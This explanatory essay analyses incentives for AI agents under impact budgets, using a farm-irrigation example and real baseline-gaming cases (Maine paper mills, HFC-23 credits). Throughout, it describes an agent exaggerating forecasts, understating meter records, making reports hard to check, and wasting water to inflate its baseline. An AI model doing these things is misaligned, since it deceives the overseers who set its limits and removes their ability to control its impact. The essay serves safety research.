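# How AI agents under an impact limit can gain by enlarging, redefining or manipulating it

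## The parts of an impact allowance

An impact allowance, also called an impact budget, is the total amount of change or harm that an AI agent may cause in a given period, by some agreed measure. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting, for instance by running pumps or placing orders, rather than only answering questions. The agent chooses how to use its allowance, but the total has to stay under a fixed number. Researchers in AI safety proposed such limits because nobody can list in advance everything that an agent ought to leave alone. But if a larger allowance would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent can gain from anything that raises the limit or makes its effects count for less, whether it does this by asking permission or by other means.

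### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted an early version of the idea on the forum LessWrong in *The Mathematics of Reduced Impact* (Armstrong, 2012). He was worried about a very capable AI with the wrong goal, and reasoned that if it changed the world only a little, people would have time to correct their errors. His sketch scored the AI on its task and subtracted a penalty that grew with the difference between the actual world and a world without the AI. One reader replied that Armstrong was writing the rules of a game that the AI would have an incentive to subvert. Another expected the AI to exert enormous power just to keep the world on the course it would have taken anyway.

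The word "budget" came a few years later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage an electrical socket or the walls, and no list will cover everything. Amodei, Olah and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. Both suggestions rest on the assumption, which seems reasonable for an office, that side effects are bad on average because they disturb surroundings that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

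Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the penalty version as a formula:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task score. To get R, they compared the world with the AI running to the world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. The comparison would cover millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

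The formula describes an impact penalty, an amount the designer subtracts from the agent's objective for each unit of counted impact. A cap is a limit that counted impact may not exceed, however much the agent would gain. Suppose one plan scores 50 on the task with 10 units of impact, and another scores 500 with 200 units. Under a cap of 20, the agent has to take the first plan. Under a penalty with μ = 1, it takes the second, because 500 − 200 = 300 and 50 − 10 = 40. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein required u to have an upper bound while R has none. If u could never exceed 60, the second plan would score at most 60 − 200 = −140.

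Choosing μ is still hard. One could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it step by step until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a single step might take the AI from inaction past the safe range. They also noted that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. That concern is central to more recent work on software agents. For example, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes that trusted software outside the agents keep a running account of the losses that a whole fleet of them cannot undo.

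### The accounting rule

Proposals differ in their mathematics but share most of their parts. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, break an impact penalty into a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a scale that trades the deviation off against the task. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list a default world, a measure of impact and a model that predicts what an action will do. For a cap, the same ingredients fit into one line of bookkeeping. Number the agent's effects 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write i for any one of them. The agent complies if

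Σᵢ wᵢ(ŷᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ B

where ŷᵢ is the recorded amount of effect i, bᵢ its baseline, wᵢ its charge rate, and B the cap. The left-hand side is the impact measure, the rule that turns the agent's effects on the world into a number. The true amount of the effect, yᵢ, appears nowhere in the inequality. It enters only through the record, and only as far as the record is right.

In an invented example, an AI agent manages a farm's irrigation. The farm ordinarily draws 200 units of groundwater a week, which is the baseline (b = 200). The agent has a weekly allowance of 100 units (B = 100), and each unit of water above the baseline uses up one unit of it (w = 1). With an accurate meter, the agent can therefore draw up to 300 units a week.

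The baseline is the level of an effect that the rule treats as what would have happened anyway, so that only the excess counts. It can't be measured, because it describes a week that never took place. Using the aquifer's level on the day the agent started counts changes caused by the neighbours' wells and the weather against the agent, which gives it a reason to interfere with both. Naiff and Goel set that option aside for this reason. Another option is to use what would happen if the agent did nothing, but on a farm that might mean that the pumps stop and the crop dies, which is not a normal week. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. For continuous work of this kind, the designer needs some ordinary, safe way of carrying on as the comparison, and somebody has to estimate what it would have involved,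 as was done for the 200 units.

The charge rate is how much of the allowance one unit of an effect uses up. It is zero for an effect that nobody counts. Suppose the district also charges for fertiliser that washes into a stream, at two units of allowance for each unit of runoff, with a baseline of zero. A week with 20 units of runoff then uses 40 of the agent's 100, and the most water it can draw falls to 260. The rates therefore set how much of one harm the agent may exchange for another, and they cannot be derived from physics. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI finds that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial in comparison. *Concrete Problems* gives a smaller example using empowerment, which measures an agent's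 influence by how precisely it can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of empowerment.

Victoria Krakovna, who has designed several impact measures, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value. If she is right, every set of charge rates depends on somebody's judgement about which harms matter, and others can try to influence that judgement.

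The record is the measured or reported amount of an effect. On the farm it comes from a flow meter on the pump. In the early proposals it came from the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI calculate R with its own probability estimates, and they list as an open problem what happens if the AI modifies the part of itself that makes those estimates. Naiff and Goel assume in a footnote that the agent does not tamper with its world model to cheat. This is a fair simplification for theory, but it amounts to assuming that ŷ equals y.

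Finally, a budget authority has to choose B, the rates w and the rule for computing b. It may be a person, an organization or a piece of software. In the farm example, it is the local water district.

### Four ways to draw 310 units

The inequality doesn't include y, so the true draw can grow while the inequality still holds. This can happen in four ways, one for each variable. The table shows each at the size that gains the agent 10 units of water.

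| Change | Baseline b | Charge rate w | True draw y | Recorded draw ŷ | Counted impact | Cap B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Raise the baseline | 210 | 1 | 310 | 310 | 100 | 100 |
| Raise the cap | 200 | 1 | 310 | 310 | 110 | 110 |
| Lower the charge rate | 200 | 10/11 | 310 | 310 | 100 | 100 |
| Understate the record | 200 | 1 | 310 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

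The aquifer loses 310 units in each of the last four rows, but an inspector who checks only whether counted impact stays within the cap will find nothing wrong. The rate is set at 10/11 so that 110 units above the baseline count as 100. The district could get the same result by declaring that 10 of the units, such as those that protect seedlings from frost, do not count.

With a single effect the inequality rearranges into an expression for the largest true draw that still complies:

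y = b + B/w + (y − ŷ)

The last term is the amount by which the record falls short of the true figure. Each unit added to the baseline or left out of the record lets the agent draw one more unit of water, and so does each unit added to the cap as long as w is 1. The cap is divided by the charge rate, so halving the rate gives the agent another 100 units, and setting it to zero removes the limit, however small B is. If all four changes in the table happened in the same week, the agent could draw 341 units rather than the 340 expected from adding the separate gains, because the lower rate applies to the higher cap as well.

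Under a penalty instead of a cap, the baseline, the charge rates and the record serve the same functions inside R, but μ replaces B. A smaller μ corresponds to a larger cap.

The extra 10 units help the agent only if the limit is binding, meaning that it stops the agent from doing something it would otherwise do. If the crops do best on 280 units, a limit of 300 is not binding. In pollution regulation, setting a limit that doesn't bind is called overallocation, which means issuing more permits than the regulated parties would have needed without any effort to cut their emissions. The shadow price of a binding limit is how much better the agent could do by its own objective if the cap were one unit higher. A positive shadow price can give the agent a control incentive, which is a reason, arising from its objective, to influence a particular variable as a means to its goal. Here that variable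 could be b, B, w or ŷ.

### Asking for room and taking it

Any of the four changes can be legitimate, since baselines can be wrong, caps can be too tight, and meters sometimes read high. In a dry summer the farm may really need 310 units, and an agent that could never bring this up would be worse and not obviously safer. A request is legitimate rather than manipulative when the budget authority decides by its own process and with true information.

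Suppose the agent sends the district its soil readings and harvest forecast and asks for 10 more units. The district checks them, deliberates as usual, and agrees. The agent now draws 310 units, and nobody has manipulated anything. If the forecast exaggerates the losses, the district follows its usual process but relies on false information. If the forecast is accurate but the agent changes the number in the district's database without waiting for an answer, the agent bypasses that process. Both are manipulation, even if the district would have agreed to an honest request.

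It helps if the two routes leave different records. In Mohammadi's design, an approved exception becomes a separate, audited allocation and the ordinary budget doesn't change, so anyone who later reads the accounts can tell whether someone accepted a risk or it got through without approval.

The line is less sharp than these cases suggest. Readings that are all correct but leave out the wetter half of the field should fail the test, since the district ends up believing something false about the farm. An honest forecasting mistake also makes the request inaccurate, but it would be harsh to call that manipulation unless the mistakes consistently give the agent more room. An agent that changes the facts before reporting them is even harder to classify. Suppose the district uses the farm's average draw as its baseline, and the agent pumps 210 units a week for a season when 200 would have been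 enough. It then truthfully reports 210, but the resulting baseline is too high because the district wanted to know what the farm would have used anyway.

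## When a limit gives an agent a reason to change it

How much the irrigation agent could gain from a larger allowance depends on what it could do with the water. Suppose that drawing x units above the ordinary 200 in a week is worth

160x − x²/2

by the agent's own objective. The first extra unit adds almost 160, and each unit after that adds one less than the unit before. Beyond 160 units, more water harms the crops.

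### What one more unit is worth

Let V(B) be the best the agent can do in a week under cap B. With an accurate meter, a baseline of 200 and a charge rate of 1, the agent can choose any x up to B, so V(B) = 160B − B²/2 when B is at most 160. Under any larger cap, the agent stops at 160 units and V(B) stays at 12,800.

Under the cap of 100, the agent gets 11,000 a week. The slope of V there is 160 − 100 = 60, which is the shadow price. Raising the cap by ten units would give the agent 11,550, a gain of 550 a week. (This is a little less than 10 × 60 because each unit is worth less than the last.) Abolishing the cap would give it 12,800, so no change to the limit can be worth more than 1,800 a week to this agent. The agent gains nothing from raising the cap above 160.

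In mathematics the shadow price is a Lagrange multiplier. At the best point of an unconstrained problem, the objective is flat in every direction. Where a constraint rules out some directions, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, the slope at the best permitted point may not be zero. The multiplier, written λ, turns this leftover slope into a price. Instead of capping the agent at 100, charge it λ for each unit beyond 100 and refund it λ for each unit short of it. The agent then maximises

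160x − x²/2 − λ(x − 100)

and stops at x = 160 − λ. The price that makes it stop at exactly 100 is 60, the same as the slope of V. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the multiplier this reading in general.

The result also holds for agents that take many actions in a row. In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity below a limit. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a system for reasoning over networks of linked facts, sets separate budgets for the size of the network, the waiting time and the amount of text. Under standard mathematical conditions, the multiplier for each budget equals the rate at which the best attainable score rises as that budget grows. These limits apply to averages, so the system can comply on average and still go over budget in some runs, whereas the farm's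 cap has to hold every week.

The same λ also determines what the other three changes are worth. In the rule w(ŷ − b) ≤ B, one more unit of cap is worth λ, and one more unit of baseline, or one unit left out of the record, is worth λw. A small cut in the charge rate w is worth λ times the size of the cut times the excess, ŷ − b. On the farm, a unit of cap, a unit of baseline, a unit missing from the record and a hundredth off the charge rate are each worth 60. The agent has about equally good reason to make any of these changes, so its choice will depend mostly on which is easiest and least likely to be noticed.

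A shadow price of zero does not prove that the agent has no incentive to change the limit. Take the two plans from the previous section, one scoring 50 with 10 units of impact and the other 500 with 200 units. Under a cap of 20, one extra unit adds nothing to the agent's score, because the larger plan still exceeds the cap. But 180 extra units would allow the larger plan and add 450. When the options are discrete like this, the slope of V may be quite misleading, and it is better to look at V(B′) − V(B) for the changes the agent could plausibly bring about.

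A cap that doesn't bind this week may also bind later. Suppose the farm has a cap of 200, and in one week out of ten a drought raises the value of water to 300x − x²/2. Raising the cap by ten units would gain nothing in an ordinary week but 950 in a drought week, so an agent that plans ahead would value the increase at 95 a week on average.

### When manipulation pays

A positive value for extra allowance is a reason to want it, but getting it by manipulation may cost more than it brings in. Let G be the gain, C the cost of the attempt, p the probability of detection and S the sanction. Manipulation pays when

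G > C + pS

If the agent can get ten more units for one week by exaggerating its forecast, G is 550. With no other cost and a 10% chance of detection, the sanction has to exceed 5,500 to make the exaggeration unprofitable on average. If the higher cap lasts for ten weeks and the district has only one chance to discover the exaggeration, the sanction has to exceed 55,000. If the district instead inspects every week, with a new 10% chance of detection each time, and detection ends the scheme, the agent can expect ten weeks of gains, or 5,500 in total, before it is sanctioned. A sanction above 5,500 is then enough, however long the scheme might have run.

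The sanction has to lower the agent's score on its own objective. A fine charged to the farm's owner won't deter the agent if the objective covers only the harvest. Suspending the agent's allowance would work, since each week limited to the baseline of 200 units lowers its score by 11,000, which is more than enough to deter an exaggeration that raises the cap for one week. If the exaggeration raises the cap for a 20-week season and has a single 10% chance of being detected, the district would have to suspend the allowance for more than ten weeks to deter it.

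Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint about AI agents and the people who can override them, uses a fuller version of the condition:

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here R is the net gain, q is the probability that the attempt succeeds, Δ is the gain if it does, c is the cost of the attempt, and d′ − d is the extra loss if it provokes an intervention. Unlike the simpler inequality, this formula allows for an attempt that fails without anyone noticing. If the district believed an exaggerated forecast only six times in ten, the expected gain would fall to 330, and a sanction above 3,300 would suffice. Clark calls an incentive a "regret" when the agent would be better off with less oversight but no available action has a positive net gain. The formula doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has measured its terms.

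An agent may also be able to influence detection and sanctions. With a sanction of 6,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is 600, which is more than the agent gains by exaggerating. If it can first lower the chance of detection to 8%, say by making its reports tedious to check, the expected loss falls to 480, which is less than the gain. Clark acknowledges that comparing single actions would miss this sequence. He compares the agent to an employee, a firm or a state contractor. These rarely remove the people they answer to, but they lobby them, withhold information from them and make themselves hard to replace. This is only an analogy, but it fits the inequality because these methods are slow and unlikely to provoke a response.

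The comparison should also include an honest request, which takes little effort and involves nothing for an inspector to detect. Suppose the district would grant six of the ten units on truthful evidence. The agent would then have 11,342 a week without manipulating anyone, and exaggeration could add only another 208. The sanction needed to deter a one-week exaggeration would fall from 5,500 to 2,080. A fair procedure for requests therefore helps deter exaggeration, at least where the agent has a reasonable case.

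### Why a penalty gives a different incentive

The previous section treated the weight μ in an impact penalty as the counterpart of the cap, which is right for the amount of water drawn. An agent penalised 60 for each counted unit draws 100 units above the baseline, as does an agent with a cap of 100. But the penalised agent loses 6,000 to the penalty and keeps 5,000, and the two agents do not gain equally from a false count.

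Suppose each agent can hide ten units from the meter every week. The capped agent gains 550, but only by pumping ten more units. The penalised agent gains 600 without pumping more, since the penalty on the next unit is still 60. The penalised agent's hiding leaves the aquifer no worse off, but it makes the record wrong. If the agents can erase the whole count, both pump 160 units. The capped agent then gains 1,800 and the penalised agent gains 7,800.

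In a wet week, when x units of extra water are worth only 80x − x²/2, the capped agent does best by drawing 80 units. Its cap allows that, so it has no reason to change the limit. The penalised agent draws 20 units, loses 1,200 to the penalty and is left with 200. Erasing the count of its impact would raise that to 3,200. A penalty gives an agent a reason to lower the count at every level of impact, while a cap gives it a reason to interfere only when the cap binds.

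The upper bound that Armstrong and Levinstein put on the task score reduces the agent's incentive to falsify R but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with a bound of 60, the cautious plan already scored 40, so falsifying R could gain the agent at most another 20.

A designer may write down a cap but train the agent with a penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common method. The training algorithm improves the agent's behaviour at a given penalty weight λ, then adjusts λ, which tends to rise when the agent breaks the limit and fall when it doesn't. As long as λ is above zero, training rewards the agent for every unit by which it lowers its measured impact, even in runs that were never near the limit. A designer can avoid this by penalising only the excess over the limit, as *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn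 Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does with a separate multiplier for each budget.

### Control incentives

So far the agent has been able to affect the cap, and its objective has covered the week in which the new cap applies, but neither has to be true. A causal influence diagram is a way to check both conditions. It has a node for the agent's decision, one for each relevant quantity in the world, and one for the agent's utility, which is its score by its own objective. Arrows represent direct causal effects and never form a loop.

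*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used such diagrams to define an "intervention incentive", which an agent has for any variable it would benefit from being able to set freely. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, found this too broad because it means a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. Their "control incentive" requires that influencing the variable be both useful and possible. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, kept this test and renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive".

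For the farm's cap over two weeks, the diagram looks like this:

```
decision --> forecast sent --> next week's cap --> next week's draw --> harvest value
   |                                                                          ^
   +---------------------------> this week's draw ----------------------------+
```

The upper path runs through next week's cap, so the diagram allows a control incentive on the cap. The diagram has only one decision, under the assumption that next week the agent will pump as much as is useful and permitted. The same test applies if the baseline, the charge rate or the meter reading replaces the cap.

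Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the formal definition with a thought experiment. The agent's decision is split into two copies, one that affects the world only through next week's cap and another that has all the other effects. The agent has a control incentive on the cap if changing the first copy changes the agent's utility. On the farm, changing that copy from "send the true forecast" to "send an exaggerated one" raises next week's harvest from 11,000 to 11,550 if the district believes it. Their own example is a man who waters his lawn. He would like to control the weather, but he has no control incentive on it because no arrow leads from his sprinkler to the weather.

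The definition covers any difference in utility, whether a gain or a loss. An agent that reports honestly because it would lose its allowance if caught lying therefore also has a control incentive on the cap, as does an agent that sends a truthful request. One still has to ask which ways of influencing the cap would benefit the agent. The definition also excludes accidental effects. If the agent's objective ends this week, heavy pumping may raise next year's baseline even though the agent has no incentive to raise it.

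The cap gives the agent a reason to change it only if the cap matters, the agent's actions can affect it, and the objective depends on the value the cap takes afterwards. The first condition fails if the cap is 200 and never binds. This changes the numbers but not the arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out that their diagrams can't compare the strength of incentives, so V(B) is needed as well. The second condition fails if the district sets the cap by a rainfall formula and the agent can touch neither the formula nor the rain gauge, because there is then no path from the decision to the cap. The third fails if the objective uses a fixed or predicted value in place of the later one, as when Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a separate model predicts.

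The last condition can be hard to judge from the objective alone. In actor-critic training, a common method, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) scores them by predicting the reward that will follow. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world and get more reward, although it fails the single-agent test for a control incentive. If the critic has learned that certain letters lead to good harvests later, its scores give an irrigation agent a reason to influence next week's cap, even though an agent trained on one score per action might appear to have no such reason.

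### Is a budget only a side constraint?

A side constraint limits what an agent may do without being one of its goals. One could argue that a budget is only a side constraint, so it doesn't give the agent a new goal. On this view, the agent's goal is a good harvest, the budget rules out some ways of getting it, and the objective gives no credit for a larger budget.

The larger harvest gives the agent a reason to raise the cap, even though it doesn't value a larger cap for its own sake. Suppose the agent plans two weeks ahead under the rule that each week's counted impact must stay within the cap in force that week. One plan is to draw 100 units above the baseline in both weeks, for a total of 22,000. Another is to draw 100 units in the first week, send the district an exaggerated forecast, and draw 110 units in the second week under the new cap of 110, for a total of 22,550. Every step of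 the second plan complies, including the one that raises the cap, because sending the forecast uses no water and 110 units is within the limit by the time the agent draws them.

The difficulty arises when the rule is "stay within whatever the cap is at the time," because the agent might then alter the cap. If the rule is "stay within 100," the agent plans with 100 as a fixed number for every future week. It won't plan to raise the cap, because a plan to draw 110 units would break the rule whatever the district has agreed to by then. If the district later decides on 110 for its own reasons, someone can enter the new figure and the agent will plan with that.

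Even with the cap fixed at 100, an agent that plans to keep its *recorded* draw within it can gain by slowing the meter or by changing the baseline or the charge rate. To remove these incentives, the agent would have to judge each plan by the true draw it expects, using today's baseline and rates. This requires the agent to predict its own effects well, and a designer can't confirm that it plans this way just by reading the budget rule.

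Another possibility is to extend the side constraint to the manipulation itself, by forbidding the agent to mislead the district or alter its records. A large enough gain can outweigh an expected sanction, but a constraint rules out any plan that breaks it, however large the gain. Clark draws a similar distinction for agents that aim at human welfare. If the welfare of manipulated overseers is one item in a sum, benefits to many other people can outweigh it, but if the overseers' autonomy is a side constraint, manipulating even one of them breaks it. Side constraints can therefore remove the incentive in principle, provided that they cover changes to the count as well as the impact counted. Writing such a rule requires deciding which influence is illegitimate, which is hard, as in the earlier example of the farm that sends correct but selective soil readings.

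### Agents that do not maximise

All of this assumes an agent that picks the plan with the highest value. Real systems are trained, and training may not produce anything that maximises a fixed objective. Clark reports that Turner, who proved some of the main theorems about power-seeking in optimal agents, has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Clark also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, which may have no preference between two outcomes even when one is slightly improved. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and they assume a system "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

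A maximising agent may also put a low value on extra room under its cap. Clark's argument doesn't cover agents that expect their overseers to correct their mistakes. If the irrigation agent takes the cap as evidence that drawing more than 300 units would damage something it ought to protect, it may value an extra unit at much less than 60, or at nothing.

A positive shadow price, then, doesn't seem to be enough to infer that a particular system will manipulate its limit. But the 550 units of value follow from the crops, the cap and the district's willingness to believe a forecast, not from the agent's psychology. Suppose developers train the agent in a simulation where the district responds to letters, and reward it for the harvest over two weeks. Runs with an exaggerated letter earn 22,550 and honest runs earn 22,000, so training will tend to strengthen whatever produced the exaggeration.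 The trained system could exaggerate out of habit, without any plan concerning the cap. If the simulated cap never moves, the letters add nothing to the reward and this training pressure is absent.

A system can also end up changing the limit without finding the best of all plans. If it usually picks the best of the few plans it considers, it will usually change the limit when that plan involves doing so. The size of the gain matters a good deal, because noise in training could easily hide the 2.5% difference between 22,000 and 22,550. Noise would be much less likely to hide the gain from wiping out the count under a penalty of 60, which takes the agent from 5,000 to 12,800 in a single week.

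## Inflating a baseline computed from past behaviour

The agent's own history is the obvious source for a budget authority's baseline, because the records already exist and describe this farm rather than an average one. But if the agent is already at work while the authority takes its measurements, the agent can raise its baseline by causing more of the effect being measured. The meter can be accurate throughout, so an inspector checking for false readings won't detect the inflation.

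### Seven weeks to the end of the limit

Suppose the water district updates the farm's baseline every week, taking 90% of the old baseline and 10% of the latest draw. This seems sensible, since it lets the baseline follow the season without jumping after one odd week. With bₜ for the baseline in week t and yₜ for the draw,

bₜ₊₁ = 0.9bₜ + 0.1yₜ

An irrigation agent that always uses its full allowance of 100 draws bₜ + 100, which gives

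bₜ₊₁ = 0.9bₜ + 0.1(bₜ + 100) = bₜ + 10

The baseline therefore rises by 10 units a week, and the agent never exceeds its limit. In week 7 the agent reaches 360 units, the amount it would draw without a limit.

| Week | Baseline | Draw | Counted impact | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 210 | 310 | 100 | 11,550 |
| 3 | 220 | 320 | 100 | 12,000 |
| 6 | 250 | 350 | 100 | 12,750 |
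| 7 | 260 | 360 | 100 | 12,800 |
| 8 | 270 | 360 | 90 | 12,800 |
| 20 | 335 | 360 | 25 | 12,800 |

After week 7 the agent has no use for more water, but the baseline keeps climbing towards 360 and counted impact falls. A district that watched only the counted figure would conclude that the farm was doing less harm to the aquifer.

In general, if the latest draw has weight a in the average and the agent uses its whole allowance B, the baseline rises by aB each week. A smaller weight only slows the rise. With a weight of 1%, the agent needs until week 61.

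None of this requires a plan, since an agent that cares only about this week's harvest also uses its full allowance every week. An agent that looks further ahead can do worse. In the wet week of the previous section, x extra units were worth 80x − x²/2, and the best choice was 80 units, worth 3,200. If the agent pumps 100 instead, it gets 3,000, but the next baseline is 210 rather than 208. If ordinary weeks follow, those two units are worth 102 in the first, 82 in the second and 62 in the third, and 312 in total before the limit stops binding. An agent that plans at least three weeks beyond the wet one therefore gains by pouring 20 units of water onto a field that doesn't need it. (It would do slightly better by wasting about 15.)

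One possible fix is to exclude from the average any period when the scheme was influencing behaviour. An electricity programme in New England had such a rule, but the rule made an inflated baseline easier to keep.

### A five-day window at a paper mill

ISO New England, the non-profit company that runs the region's power grid, used to pay large customers for using less electricity when demand was high. On a day when it accepted a customer's offer, the payment depended on the customer's baseline minus its metered use. The scheme had no cap, and a higher baseline earned customers money rather than a larger allowance, but they could inflate it in the same way.

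A new participant's baseline was its average draw from the grid over its first five business days. ISO New England then updated the baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted the participant's offer. The exception made sense because participants were supposed to draw less than usual on those days, which would have lowered their baselines. But a participant whose offers were accepted every day could keep its first baseline indefinitely.

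The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets in the United States, investigated two paper mills in Maine that had joined the programme in 2007, including Lincoln Paper and Tissue. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), Lincoln used about 20 megawatts (MW) day and night, normally taking about 16 from the grid and most of the rest from an on-site generator. On each of the five measurement days, it turned the generator down by about 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m., when the programme's hours began, and turned it up again at 6 p.m. The replacement power cost about $10,000. Afterwards the mill ran its generator as usual, and its normal draw from the grid looked like a reduction of 3 MW.

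Lincoln then offered a reduction on almost every working day at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the programme allowed. The market price was nearly always higher, so ISO New England accepted all but seven days' offers, five of which failed because the mill missed the deadline. Lincoln had twice confirmed with Constellation NewEnergy, the company that enrolled it, that accepted offers would freeze the baseline. Over about six months, ISO New England paid $445,901 for Lincoln's participation. Constellation kept 15%, and Lincoln received $379,016.

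The mill didn't dispute that it had turned the generator down. It said that nobody had told it how to set a baseline with a generator on site, that no rule forbade what it did, and that Constellation and ISO New England could both see its meter data. It also called the generator unreliable. Lincoln had spent over $300,000 on repairs the winter before, and it said it had wanted a baseline that reflected running without the machine. It also argued that the generator was a way of reducing demand on the grid, so switching it off was the correct way to find out how much power the mill would draw without it.

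The last argument concerns what the mill would have done without the payments. If it ran its generator only because of them, a baseline that left the generator out would have been correct. FERC answered that Lincoln was likely to run the generator whether or not anyone paid, and found no evidence from the time that doubts about it had influenced the baseline. The hours also seem hard to explain innocently, since a mill that distrusted its generator would probably not have gone back to relying on it every evening at six.

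Lincoln also claimed that $154,702 of the payments had rewarded real reductions, since on some days it drew less power than even an uninflated baseline would have predicted. FERC's enforcement staff replied that the mill had never intended to provide any reductions. A false baseline makes it difficult to tell a response to the programme from an ordinary dip in production.

FERC ordered Lincoln to return the $379,016 and pay a $5 million penalty. Lincoln did not pay, and FERC went to court. In April 2016, District Judge Woodlock refused to dismiss the case in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman* (2016), but he didn't decide whether there had been fraud. By then the mill was bankrupt. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted both sums as claims on what remained of the company, without admitting or denying fraud. FERC noted that nobody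 yet knew how much Lincoln would pay.

The second mill, Rumford Paper Company, did the same thing on a larger scale. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Rumford cut its own generation by 30 to 40 MW for the five days, spent $120,000 on replacement power and received $2,836,419. Its managers had repeatedly questioned whether the plan was legitimate, but the consultant who proposed it, Richard Silkman of Competitive Energy Services, assured them that it was. Rumford agreed to return the money and pay a $10 million penalty, but it too was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3,036,419 in total.

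That is only $200,000 more than Rumford had received. By the previous section's inequality, G > C + pS, a mill that expected to pay this amount if caught would have found the scheme profitable at any chance of detection below about 89%. This calculation is made in hindsight, since Rumford could not have known it would pay so little. Still, a sanction deters only as far as the authority can collect it, and collection was also slow. Silkman and his firm settled in November 2020, thirteen years after the measurement window. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* (2020) lists penalties of $600,000 for him and $708,159 for the firm, which also had to return $166,841.

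ISO New England had closed the loophole much earlier. In February 2008 it tied the minimum offer to fuel prices, and the minimum rose from $50 to $121. Customers could no longer be almost sure that an offer at the minimum price would be accepted, and each day without an accepted offer counted toward the baseline average.

### Waste gas made to be destroyed

The mills had to waste money for only five days, but carbon credits for destroying industrial waste gases gave chemical plants a reason to keep producing those gases for years, because they could earn more by destroying more.

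The plants made HCFC-22, a gas used in refrigeration and air conditioning. The process also yields some HFC-23, an unwanted greenhouse gas. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, plants in developing countries could burn the HFC-23 and sell credits for the avoided emissions to polluters in richer countries. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) shows why this was attractive. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, and the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and little to run. Plants could also partly control how much HFC-23 they made. The amount could exceed 4% of HCFC-22 output, but one advanced plant had brought it down to 1.37%.

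The rules used a plant's historical ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 to predict what it would go on producing. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it than in periods when they could. Total output of HCFC-22 also appeared to depend mainly on the crediting rules, which suggests that some plants were making HCFC-22, a refrigerant, to obtain the HFC-23 waste. EIA, an environmental campaign group, described one plant that stopped production when it could earn no more credits and resumed when it became eligible again.

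The clearest figures come from Russia, which took part in a parallel scheme called Joint Implementation. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* explains that this scheme let one industrialised country sell its emission reductions to another. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas used in electrical equipment. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF₆ at a plant in Perm equalled 2% of its useful SF₆ production before the plant could earn credits, and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010.

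Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. At 2008 prices these would have been worth more than €560 million, but by 2015 the price had fallen below €1 per credit. The timing of the change is not entirely clear, but the Stockholm Environment Institute says that in 2011 the operators of three plants removed safeguards from their methods and then increased production of the waste gases. The accounts agree that waste rose to unprecedented levels once it earned credits, while the plants' useful output did not rise with it.

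Munnings and colleagues dispute how much damage this did in the developing countries. They examined twelve HFC-23 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. Perverse incentives gave plants credits for reductions that weren't real, but some baselines were deliberately set low, so plants also made real reductions that earned no credits. They estimate that the two nearly cancelled out. Their calculation assumes that the plants would not have installed the burners without the scheme, and it excludes the Russian plants, which followed different rules.

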